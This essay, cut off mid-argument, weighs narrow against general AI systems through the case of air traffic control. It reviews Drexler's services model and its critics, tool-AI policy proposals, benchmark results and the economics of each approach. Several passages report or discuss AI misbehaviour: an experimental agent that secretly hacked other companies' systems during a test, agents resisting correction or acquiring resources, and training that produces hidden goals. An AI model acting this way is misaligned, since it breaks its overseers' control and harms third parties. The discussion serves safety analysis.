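# Creative reasoning and narrow task performance in AI systems, and the case for narrow deployment

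## Narrow systems, creative reasoning and the work of air traffic control

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart, in the air and on the ground, and keeps them moving in good order. People do most of the work, with the help of radar, radio and software that warns them of trouble. Researchers are now building programs that could take over part of the controller's job. Should software that keeps aircraft apart also be able to invent new solutions? If it could, how much more computation and energy would it use, and how much less predictable would it be? The same questions apply to many other jobs that look routine.

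*Conflict Detection*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes a routine conflict in which one aircraft would trail another by 20 nautical miles if they flew at the same speed, but it flies 60 knots faster and so gains a mile every minute. After fifteen minutes the gap is down to 5 miles, the usual separation (the minimum distance between aircraft) in cruising flight, and it is still shrinking. A controller can find this conflict with arithmetic and resolve it by turning one of the aircraft or changing its height or speed. If the faster aircraft had also lost its radio, and the airport both were heading for had just closed, those options might not be enough, and a human controller would have to devise another solution.

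A narrow system is one that its makers build, and its operators permit, to do a single bounded kind of task. A general model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt. Creative open-ended reasoning means generating and testing possible answers when neither the method nor the set of answers is fixed in advance. The dispute is over whether a narrow system for a job like air traffic control should have this ability, have access to it, or do without it.

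### Four properties that vary separately

Breadth of ability, length of deliberation, freedom to act and search for novelty are separate properties, and an AI system can have a lot of one and very little of another. People who want a narrow system often combine them, picturing a program that does one job, answers at once, has little power and never surprises anyone.

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can attempt, and deliberation is the computation it does before it answers. A chess engine can only play chess, but it may examine many millions of positions before it moves. A chatbot can name the capital of Peru, draft a contract or translate a poem, but it names the capital with hardly any deliberation. A narrow system therefore does not necessarily use little electricity. A chess engine left analysing a position overnight will use far more than a chatbot uses to give a one-word answer.

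*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the airspace over London for training and testing "AI agents". In the paper, the term covers anything from a tool that highlights possible conflicts and proposes remedies to a system with some control over the aircraft. The same program could be used at either end of that range, depending on what it is permitted to do. Its abilities would be the same, but its mistakes would have very different consequences.

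Systems also differ in whether they search for novelty, meaning answers beyond those that somebody has already listed. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, Agent Mallard, that deliberates a good deal but does not look for such answers. Every few seconds it takes the positions and flight plans of all aircraft in its area and simulates up to an hour ahead, with variations in the wind, slow responses from pilots and a fifteen-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft come too close in the simulation, the program tries remedies from a ranked list of standard ones that came from expert controllers. It then simulates the whole area again, because resolving one conflict can cause another further along. If that happens, it works on the new conflict in the same way, and backtracks to try other remedies when it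 gets stuck.

The prototype may combine moves in a way no controller has ever used, but each move is familiar, and a person can trace it to the conflict that prompted it. Kent and his co-workers have so far tried the prototype in simplified scenarios and walked UK controllers through its behaviour. This work shows that long deliberation can be combined with a fixed list of remedies, but not that the list is long enough for real traffic.

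### What makes a system open-ended

Some definitions of novelty are so loose that a random number generator would satisfy them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) offer a tighter definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, where a system is open-ended to a given observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

Let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's error in predicting the item that appears at time T after seeing everything up to an earlier time t, and let E be the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. This means that whenever the observer stops watching, each future item is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)], which means that watching for longer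 always makes later items easier to predict.

The paper's television example shows why both halves are necessary. A screen of random static is learnable for a while, but once the observer knows the statistics of the noise, there is nothing left to discover. If somebody keeps switching the set to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but what the observer learned from earlier channels doesn't help with the next. Neither case is open-ended. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A system that keeps designing new aircraft would be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them.

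A fixed task has a standard set beforehand, such as 5 miles between every pair of aircraft, and a system either meets it or fails. A system that meets it the same way ten thousand times has succeeded. An open-ended system has no such standard to meet, and it would no longer count as open-ended if it repeated itself endlessly. A controller who knew Mallard's list by heart would soon have little left to learn from its output, which is an advantage in a tool that keeps aircraft apart.

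The definition also requires more than an emergency does, because it concerns an unending stream of novelties, whereas the controller with the silent aircraft and the closed airport needs one good answer that is not on the list. A system could find that answer through creative open-ended reasoning and still not be open-ended in the formal sense. Arguments against putting an endlessly inventive system in charge of traffic therefore do not settle whether a program should ever be allowed to improvise.

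A system can also be open-ended without being broad. Hughes and colleagues give the example, among others, of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. During training, it produced a sequence of new styles of play. These were novel to professionals, who would seldom have chosen such moves, and learnable, because people who studied them won more often against the program. Yet AlphaGo could only play Go. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues judged foundation models (large models, including language models, trained on very broad data) to be general but not open-ended. They argued that an observer who had fully modelled a fixed body of training data would eventually stop being surprised by a model trained on that data.

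That verdict applies narrowly. The authors acknowledged that retraining on new data weakens it, as does the model's ability to work with new material in its input. They also counted as open-ended a system in which a language model repeatedly makes suggestions and a program checks them. That system had already found new results in pure mathematics. Whether a language model can search for novelty therefore depends heavily on what its users connect it to.

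### How a language model deliberates

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, often but not always the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 rounds. Longer answers therefore take more computation, but the amount per token is about the same whether the writing is dull or brilliant.

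A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, as ordinary tokens, before it answers. Developers usually make one by training an existing model further on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and rewarding the attempts that end correctly. In the intermediate steps, the model can split a problem up, try an approach, find a mistake and start over, so it may write thousands of tokens before giving a one-word answer. Engineers call the computation used while answering test-time compute, and they can also increase it by running several attempts and choosing among them. More test-time compute doesn't necessarily mean more creativity, since a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on a long multiplication by the method that schools teach.

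All this takes place during inference, when a trained model is run. During training, which comes first, software repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of data, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts its parameters slightly. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, while each answer adds to the cost of inference. In ordinary use, the parameters do not change during inference, so a model does not learn from the aircraft it has just handled unless someone trains it again.

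This division matters for creativity because a search for novelty that takes a lot of computation can happen entirely in training and leave a fixed product behind. AlphaGo developed strange new styles of play over the course of training, and its makers could have frozen any one of them and used it unchanged for years. The need for creativity can therefore mean that engineers need it while they design the system, or that the system needs it while aircraft are in the air. Creativity adds to the computation required for each decision only in the second case.

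### The layers of air traffic control

Some parts of air traffic control leave more room for either sense than others. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a working paper from the United Nations' aviation agency, divides conflict management into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision, and collision avoidance. Flow management handles much of the strategic layer, controllers provide separation, and equipment on board the aircraft handles collision avoidance.

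Flow management matches the number of flights to what airspace and airports can handle. Pierre's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) describes how this works at Eurocontrol, which coordinates traffic across Europe. Planning for major events starts seven days or more ahead. Over the last six days, staff compare expected demand with expected capacity, and on the day they adjust the plan for problems such as storms and staff shortages. They can divide busy airspace among more controllers, change flights' routes or altitudes, or hold flights on the ground. Much of this is negotiation among airlines, airports, military authorities and control centres. If they cannot agree on whether to restrict traffic in one centre's area, that centre's flow managers decide.

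Once they have decided, a largely automatic program takes over. If a region can accept 28 flights an hour for four hours, the program creates 112 slots about two minutes apart and assigns flights to them, initially in order of expected arrival. It sends each airline its take-off time two hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand, then looks for an improvement every minute. This layer therefore includes some of the most open-ended and some of the most mechanical work in the system. It is also the layer with time for long deliberation, since people can examine a proposed plan well before any aircraft flies it.

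Sources use the word "tactical" differently. LibreTexts' *Air Traffic Management (ATM) services*, part of an open textbook, reserves it for air traffic control proper, whereas Pierre also applies it to flow management on the day of the flight. In the sense relevant to Mallard, tactical control means instructing individual aircraft minute by minute to keep them separated.

Each tactical controller manages a block of airspace called a sector. Pepper and colleagues describe 32 basic sectors over London, which supervisors merge into between 5 and 15 larger ones depending on traffic. One tactical controller normally runs each larger sector, often alongside a planning controller. The simulator offers an agent 11 kinds of instruction, which reflect those in common use at the London centre, such as flying a given heading, climbing to a given level, changing speed or contacting the next sector. Controllers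 look minutes ahead. The software described in SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) warns of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes in advance, and the last-resort alarms on the ground give up to two minutes' warning, according to SKYbrary's *Safety Nets* (2026).

Most of this work follows set procedure, and most conflicts are simple. SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* (2025) notes that conflicts among three or more aircraft are rare, and that controllers can usually treat them as several pairs at once. But the rules deliberately don't cover everything. The American controllers' rule book, which opens with *Chapter 1. General* (2025) and is published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, prescribes procedures and even phrasing, but requires controllers to "exercise their best judgment" in situations it does not cover. An older edition put separation and safety alerts ahead of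 every other duty, but explained that no standard list of priorities could suit every conceivable situation. Whoever automates the job has to decide how the system should handle situations the rules don't cover.

LibreTexts' *Air Traffic Control* divides controllers' work into area control, which covers cruising flight, approach control around airports, and aerodrome control, better known as tower control. Tower controllers manage aircraft and vehicles on the runways and taxiways, as well as aircraft in the air close to the airport, on timescales of seconds to a few minutes. Runway rules and standard phrases closely constrain each clearance. Controllers use their judgment to sequence traffic, such as deciding whether a departure will fit between two arrivals, and to handle whatever goes wrong on the ground, such as a pilot taking a wrong turn or a truck being in the wrong place.

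Onboard collision avoidance allows the least time and discretion. Katz (2025) describes the two families of equipment that regulators have accepted, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) and its successor, ACAS X. Versions of these are the only such systems that European rules currently require, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). The equipment estimates the time until two aircraft are at their closest. According to training guidance from SKYbrary, it alerts the pilots to the other aircraft between 15 and 48 seconds before that moment, and issues an instruction to climb or descend between 15 and 35 seconds before it. The two aircraft exchange signals so that one climbs while the other descends. SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* gives the aim as a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, rather than normal separation. Pilots are expected to comply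 at once, according to SKYbrary's *Safety Nets*.

ICAO wants collision avoidance to work independently of the equipment that provides separation, because it must act when separation has failed. ICAO also excludes collision avoidance from the calculation of how safe the separation layer has to be. On that principle, a designer who gives tactical control to an inventive program cannot excuse the program's errors by pointing to the collision avoidance equipment in the cockpit.

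## The case for keeping systems narrow

Separation between aircraft has to be safe without help from cockpit equipment, so a cautious designer might give the software that provides it as little freedom as the job allows. People defend narrow systems like this with three arguments. Some say that ability a task doesn't use is wasteful, some that a system with a bounded task is easier to control, and some that governments should forbid certain combinations of abilities. Each argument has its own premises, so any of them could fail without the others failing.

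### Ability that the task doesn't use

The argument from economy has three premises: that a routine task uses only a small part of a general model's abilities, that the unused part makes every run slower and more expensive, and that a smaller system can do the useful part just as well. If all three are true, a machine should have no more ability than its task uses.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum post entered for an essay prize, makes a bold case for narrow systems over artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a machine that can keep adding to its skills without limit. The writer thinks researchers will probably overcome the main obstacles to AGI within five to ten years, but that the result will disappoint. Given equal data, computing power and memory, and a real business or military objective, the writer would bet on 1,000 different narrow networks against a single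 AGI. The AGI would take longer to train, and longer to check because people could ask it to do so many things. It would also answer slowly and use thousands of times more computation, because every request would have to pass through an enormous network.

The post offers no measurements, and the bet compares many specialists with one oversized generalist. An air traffic control centre automating a single job would choose between one specialist and one generalist, and the generalist could be of moderate size. Delay would still matter there, because a slower version of Agent Mallard, the prototype controller, could try fewer remedies in the time available.

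In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case about AI agents, by which they mean programs that use a language model and other software to work through a task. They work for the chipmaker NVIDIA but present the views as their own. NVIDIA sells hardware for models of many sizes, so it isn't obvious which conclusion would benefit the company, though several of the small models and tools they cite as evidence are NVIDIA products.

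Developers of agents typically take a model that can attempt almost anything and write long instructions to confine it to a few repetitive jobs. Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model with some extra training in those jobs would do instead. They count a model as small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one person's agent, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain a small model overnight, using the agent's own records as examples.

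Another argument for narrow systems is that surplus ability can cause errors. The software around an agent usually expects answers in one exact format. A general model can produce many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, whereas developers can train a small model to use only one. Similarly, a program that issues air traffic clearances should stick to the standard phrases, because a wider vocabulary would give it more ways to confuse a pilot.

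Belcak and colleagues also examined three open-source agents and estimated what share of their calls to large models could go to small ones instead. They estimated about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on the kinds of calls each agent makes, without swapping in small models and measuring the results. They thought small models would struggle with tasks such as debugging, planning that has to adapt, and handling errors that follow no set pattern. By these estimates, much of the less routine work would stay with large models, at least at first.

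A common objection is that the larger of two models from the same generation will do better at any language task, however narrow. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can train the small model further on the task and can afford to let it reason for longer. They add that agents break complex problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding is of little use. They are less sure about cost, because a provider can keep the hardware for a shared general model busy with requests from many customers, while the hardware for a specialised model may sit idle for much of the day. They accept that this could cancel out the savings in some cases.

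The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models as the default. It reserves large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgment that requires nuanced understanding. Most separation work is safety-critical but needs little nuance, whereas the controller with the silent aircraft and the closed airport needs nuanced judgment as well. Economy therefore justifies running a small system most of the time, as long as a larger one is available for cases like this.

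### Services with limits

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, challenged the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He expected developers to build services instead, which "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A system can be large and expensive and still be narrow in this sense.

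Drexler's main example is translation. A translation service takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology might improve its translations, but he sees no reason for it to use that knowledge for anything else. He would limit the task a system performs while allowing it whatever knowledge the task requires. Cotton-Barratt's *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026) identifies the rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of this outlook. Skill, learning and ambition come together in people, but Drexler thinks engineers can supply them separately.

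One premise of his argument is that the most extreme risks come from open-ended goals. An agent whose goal extends indefinitely into the future has reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both would help with almost any such goal. A service that has to finish its task within seconds gains nothing from either, and would do the task worse if it tried.

Drexler's other premise is that strong pressure to do one job well makes a system narrower. He compares a racing car, which is useless for carrying a load of passengers, with a bus, which will never break a speed record. If developers reward a system for its performance on a bounded task, and penalise it for side effects and for the computation it uses, training will tend to remove abilities that the task doesn't need. They can even set the penalty above the real price of computation, purely to keep the system lean. This reasoning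 applies only if the task has limits in space, time and scope, and if developers impose the penalties. Tactical control seems a good candidate because the sector limits it in space, a short planning horizon limits it in time, and a standard set of instructions limits what a program can do.

Drexler argued that services like these could together cover everything a general agent would do. He reasoned that no single task requires every ability, so people would want a general agent for its capacity to take on new tasks. Developing an AI system is itself a set of tasks, such as choosing a design, training and testing. If some services could develop others, the set could grow to meet any demand, although no single service could do everything. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

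He pictured tasks as points in a space and services as tiles that cover parts of it. Software could represent a task and a service as two lists of numbers, q and k, and measure their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · k) / (|q| |k|). The cosine is 1 when q and k point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated, so a dispatcher could send each task to the service with the highest score. If a task fell into a gap between tiles, a slower service could train a new system to fill the gap. Even slower services could do the necessary research.

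The gaps are a problem for air traffic control because filling them takes time. Flow managers who start planning a week ahead might have time to wait for a new service, but a tactical controller has only minutes. Either a service broad enough to handle the emergency must already be in place, or a person must be ready to take over. Drexler also thought that people would be tempted to hand tactical decisions to machines because machines react faster, but would have little reason to hand over strategic ones. In air traffic control, machines would then be making the decisions that leave the least time to fill a gap.

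### Replies to Drexler

Drexler stressed that developers can separate learning from performance, so that each version they release is fixed and already tested. The prize essay goes further and treats this as a guarantee of safety. Its writer argues that a network with frozen parameters can't form memories, and so can't carry out a multi-step plan, because it has no record of which steps it has finished.

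The weakness in this kind of argument is that a trained system with access to an external memory might still plan while it runs, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his summary and critique of Drexler's report of the same title. A language model's own text already serves as such a memory, and agents can also keep notes in files. Freezing the parameters makes a system easier to test, but a designer who wants to rule out long plans also has to control what the system can store and read back.

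Shah's main disagreement with Drexler was about performance. In computer vision and language processing, a single network trained on a whole task had tended to beat a chain of separately designed parts. Shah therefore expected integrated systems to replace services once developers had enough data and computing power, though services would come first because they need less computation. Drexler replied that integrated agents only seem simpler because people imagine their workings hidden inside a box. They disagreed less about whether integrated systems would have limits. Shah thought it reasonable to expect even these systems to specialise in bounded tasks, without searching broadly for long-term plans, though he still worried that training might produce hidden goals. A single network could therefore handle all of tactical control and still have a bounded job, even if nobody understood how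 it worked.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Drexler's proposal that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent. He doubted that many complex tasks divide cleanly. To write the essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that work among services. A service that coordinated all the others might also need broad knowledge and long-term plans, which Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo agreed, however, that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed.

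Air traffic control is easier to divide into separate tasks than essay-writing, since controllers already work by sectors and by pairs of aircraft. But closing a busy airport affects many sectors at once. Ngo's objection is weak for two aircraft on crossing paths, and much stronger for a disruption that affects several sectors.

In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai raised a different worry, that a service with firm limits on its own work could still produce a plan with no such limits. Asked for a cure for cancer, a planning service might produce a plan that would wipe out humanity, and someone could connect the service to software that carries out plans. Shah answered that people could inspect the plan first. A tactical controller would leave them little time to do so.

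Large language models then changed the debate. Barnett, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), wrote that the report had neglected foundation models and had left him picturing developers training a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. Drexler, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single general technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his earlier argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services.

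He kept the rest of his position. Developers were using further training and instructions to fit general models to particular tasks, which he took as a sign that generality makes specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer. In the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he continues to favour structured workflows over autonomous agents with their own agendas.

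The concession matters to anyone who plans to make a narrow system out of a general model, because the model's parameters may still contain unwanted abilities. Drexler's racing car was built without room for passengers, whereas a narrowed general model is more like a bus with most of the seats roped off. Unless further training removes the unwanted abilities, the system's limits depend on the instructions and software around the model.

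### Tool AI as a policy

Drexler thought that engineering and commerce already favoured services, and that safety guidelines could reinforce the trend. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who help lead the campaigning organisation Future of Life Institute, think companies are heading the other way. They want to prohibit AGI and have developers build "tool AI" instead. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a talk in which Tegmark called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

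*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Beyond Tool AI*, TWiT's account of an interview with Aguirre, defines intelligence as performance that matches or exceeds a human's, generality as ability across many fields, and autonomy as pursuing goals independently. Aguirre said in the interview that most current systems are tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something".

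The restriction would apply to systems that combine high levels of all three properties. According to the campaign page for *Keep the Future Human*, nobody should build these systems until developers can guarantee that they are secure. Systems with only one or two of the properties would remain available. *The 95% AI*, Web Summit's summary of a talk by Tegmark, gives the examples of self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Aguirre counts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic.

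The combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence matters because people keep some control over a system that lacks any one of them. A system without autonomy waits for instructions, one without generality can't function outside its own field, and one without high intelligence can be outwitted. A system with all three could do its supervisors' work as well as its own, and might resist their attempts to correct it. In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them.

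Under these criteria, a program could keep aircraft a safe distance apart without human help, and do it better than any person, as long as it could do little else. A highly capable general model could advise controllers when they asked, but the restriction would apply if it issued instructions on its own authority. The restriction could also apply if a narrow program automatically carried out the general model's recommendations, because the pair would have all three properties even though neither part did. Creativity is not one of the three, so a narrow program that invented its own manoeuvres could still count as a tool.

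In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed using powerful general networks during development to discover algorithms, then deploying conventional code with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended. The creative work would be finished before the software was put into use, as with a frozen version of AlphaGo.

The policy assumes that nobody can yet guarantee control of a system with all three properties, that people can control the alternatives, and that the alternatives provide most of what people want from AI. Events in 2026 have strengthened the first assumption. OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had secretly hacked into several other companies' systems during a supposedly controlled test. In July, Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have goals they can actively pursue, and called the agent a "canary in the coal mine". Over 1,100 scientists and senior employees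 of AI companies have called on the US government to back international efforts to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

The incident is much weaker evidence that narrow systems are safe. *Keep the Future Human* defines tool AI as AI that is a controllable tool, so tool AI is controllable by definition, but this doesn't establish which real programs qualify. Aguirre describes such systems only as "probably, in principle" manageable. He is more confident about the benefits, and thinks tools can provide almost everything humanity wants from AI.

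### The factual claims behind the case

The arguments for narrow systems depend on several claims that evidence could support or refute:

- A routine job such as keeping aircraft apart uses only a small part of a general model's ability, and a smaller system can do that part at least as well.
- Surplus ability has a noticeable price, whether in computation, energy and delay or in extra mistakes.
- Engineers can divide the work into tasks with clear limits, without losing much where the tasks meet.
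- Those limits hold in practice, even if the system has a memory, exchanges information with other software or started life as a general model.
- People can predict and check the behaviour of a narrow system more reliably than that of a general one.
- Situations outside the limits are rare, and the system or its supervisors can recognise them early enough for somebody else to take over.
- Narrow tools can deliver most of the benefits that people hope to get from AGI.

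## The case for using general systems even for routine work

People who would give even routine work to a general model think it does the job better than a small system, or soon will. They also think its breadth costs less than it seems to, because many users share the cost. Some add that competition will favour general systems anyway, and that a job like air traffic control is routine only when nothing goes wrong.

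### Better performance from general methods

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known argument from performance. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the supply were fixed, in which case they could improve a program only by building in human knowledge. That can help within a single project, but over a slightly longer period far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

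In 1997, a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and Sutton writes that the win dismayed them.

But that machine was a narrow system. Sutton's lesson is about how people build systems, and a general method can produce a system that does only one thing. In air traffic control, the lesson counts most directly against hand-written expertise, such as the ranked list of remedies in Agent Mallard. To use the lesson to argue for general models, an advocate also has to show that a broad system does better at the particular job.

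Programming contests offer a partial test. Contestants write programs to solve mathematical puzzles, and a computer scores them. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of the general reasoning model o1 built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high-school students. Engineers trained o1 further on programming and added a strategy they had designed by hand. The system split each problem into the subtasks that earn separate marks and generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

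A later model, o3, had more reinforcement learning but no hand-built contest strategy. The researchers gave it each olympiad problem whole, generated about 1,000 answers and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow, simple program that was easy to trust and comparing its outputs with those of its faster one.

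| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | IOI 2024 score, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | no score reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 156 (average for 50 programs picked at random) |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. The hand-built strategy clearly helped o1-ioi, but o3, the next model, gained much more without it. The comparison shows that a specialised system can be out of date within one generation of general models. It doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o3 also had more training and, for the olympiad problems, newer data.

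Later contests had similar results. OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose models in the 2025 olympiad instead of training a custom model, and they finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). In July 2026, an OpenAI model with a little surrounding software competed against 12 of the world's best competitive programmers at the AtCoder finals in Japan. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It also won the division for open-ended problems, which a human had won the year before.

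Specialized systems have succeeded too. Using NVIDIA's models, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) built a system for the 2026 olympiad that scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. As they describe in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, they trained a large general model further on worked solutions to contest problems and adapted their procedure to this contest. With their standard procedure, the system averaged 521.7 over five runs, which ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. Adapting the procedure to the contest may therefore have added little.

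In Ficek and colleagues' results on the 2025 problems, specialising saved a great deal of computation but didn't produce the best model. Their small specialist, with 3 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token), earned 48.5% of the marks on a single attempt, slightly more than the 45.5% earned by a general model with 55 billion. But GLM-5.2, a stronger general model, earned 66.0%. When they trained their large specialist on GLM-5.2's worked solutions, it reached only 59.4%.

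Some comparisons in other fields also favour general models. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about real experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science specialists averaged 25.0%, although the specialists may also have differed in size and training. Leading general models also beat every counselling model in *PsychePass* (2026), a test of therapeutic skill. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two more closely matched models, both from the same 8-billion-parameter family. The one with extra medical training did worse on medical jargon than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about specialist terms.

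Specialised systems do better on some other tasks. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a model trained on German tax law beat all but one of its rivals on exam questions. Noeri, which sells customised AI and so has an interest in the result, reports a larger win in *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026). Its specialised system scored 66.0% on a set of finance and law tasks at about 13 cents a task, while Claude Opus 5.5, a leading general model, scored 55.4% at 52 cents.

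The specialist win most relevant to air traffic control is in flight prediction, which conflict detection depends on. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting programs and language models on predicting a light aircraft's next position and attitude from real flight data. A purpose-built forecaster had an average error of 7.01 on the benchmark's scale, while the language models had errors of about 11 to 14. In climb and approach, where height, speed and configuration change together, the language models' errors rose above 13 but the forecaster's stayed below 8. The language models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better. Unlike the forecaster, they could follow instructions in words, but accurate position predictions matter more for conflict detection.

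### Spreading the cost of training

A general model is expensive to train, but its developer can spread the cost over thousands of uses. Each narrow system needs its own data, testing and upkeep. A small calculation with invented figures shows when sharing one general model costs less than building separate narrow systems.

Suppose that training a general model costs F = $500 million. Adapting it to one task and testing it there costs a = $0.8 million, and over the system's life it costs r = $0.2 million more to run than a narrow system would. Building, testing and maintaining a narrow system for the task costs n = $2 million. Leaving out the running costs that both have in common, the general model costs F + N(a + r) for N tasks, and separate narrow systems cost Nn. The two totals are equal when

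N = F / (n − a − r) = 500 / (2 − 0.8 − 0.2) = 500 tasks.

Every task beyond the 500th saves $1 million. At 5,000 tasks, each task's share of the training cost falls to $100,000. An air traffic control centre wouldn't need hundreds of tasks of its own to save money, because it would share the training cost with banks, hospitals and the model's other users.

The break-even point depends heavily on the costs of each task. If the extra running cost rises to $0.7 million, perhaps because the program has to check the traffic every few seconds, the break-even point doubles to 1,000 tasks. If adapting and testing the general model costs $1.8 million, the saving disappears, and no number of tasks will pay for the training. That could easily happen in air traffic control, where testers would have to check a system that can produce far more kinds of output than the job needs. Falling energy use per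 query would favour the general model.

The resources needed to build a narrow system vary enormously. To train their small contest specialist, Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems, generated 1.2 million worked solutions with another model and used 64 high-end processors. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a visual-puzzle specialist that needed far fewer resources. Training its 75-million-parameter network from scratch and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor. The network performed about as well as much larger reasoning models. The puzzles have a clear structure that the designers could build into the network. Separation also has a clear structure, so it is a promising candidate for a specialist that needs few resources.

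Labour is easy to leave out of these cost comparisons. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, achieved this saving on a banking benchmark by adapting the instructions to each model, but his figures exclude developers' time. That time may hardly matter for a system that handles millions of similar requests, but it could be the largest cost for one that a few control centres use.

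A general model may also need less adapting than buyers expect. *MedMeta* (2026) compared a general model with a medically trained version of it at drawing conclusions from clinical studies. The specialist did better when the models relied on memory, but the difference largely disappeared once they could consult the relevant material. Similarly, a control centre might do better to give a general model good access to its procedures than to retrain it on them. The drawback of sharing a model is that one faulty update could reach every centre on the same day.

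### Competition and freedom to act

Even if narrow systems are good enough, organisations that use them may lose to rivals that don't. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that systems free to act, which he calls agents, will outperform passive tools. He defines a tool more strictly than Aguirre does, as a system that only computes an answer and leaves a person to decide whether to act on it. By that definition, even a narrow program would be an agent if it issued instructions to aircraft by itself.

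Part of the argument is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. More generally, if people account for a fraction h of the time, faster software can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/h. As the software improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

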